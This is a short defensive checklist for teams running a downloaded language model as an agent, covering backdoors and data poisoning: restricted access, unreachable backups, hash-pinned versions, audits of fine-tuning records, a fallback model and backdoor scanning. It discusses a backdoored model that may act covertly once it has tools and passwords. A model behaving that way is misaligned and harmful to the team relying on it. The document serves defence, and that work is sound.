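A team that downloads a model can't filter its pretraining data or afford to repeat its training, so money spent defending against poisoned web data would be wasted. If the team's expected loss is $20,000, the 37% rule limits its defence spending to about $7,400, most of which will go on staff time.

1. Give the agent access to one project and a short list of addresses, and keep backups it can't reach. This should take a day or two and is worth doing before the team runs any downloaded model.
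2. Choose an established publisher, pin exact versions by hash and refuse model files that run code when they open. The tools for this are free.
3. Read a random sample of the fine-tuning records, and have a program list every outside address in the full set.
4. Keep a second model from a different publisher working in the same setup. Switching to it would take hours, and the team could also use it to review risky changes before they go live.
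5. Run a backdoor scanner if the weights came from a little-known source, and treat a clean result as weak evidence.

Further fine-tuning belongs on the list only if the team needs it for other reasons. It may weaken a backdoor, but the team couldn't tell whether it had worked. A team that can't complete the first two steps should use the model only as a chatbot, without tools or passwords.
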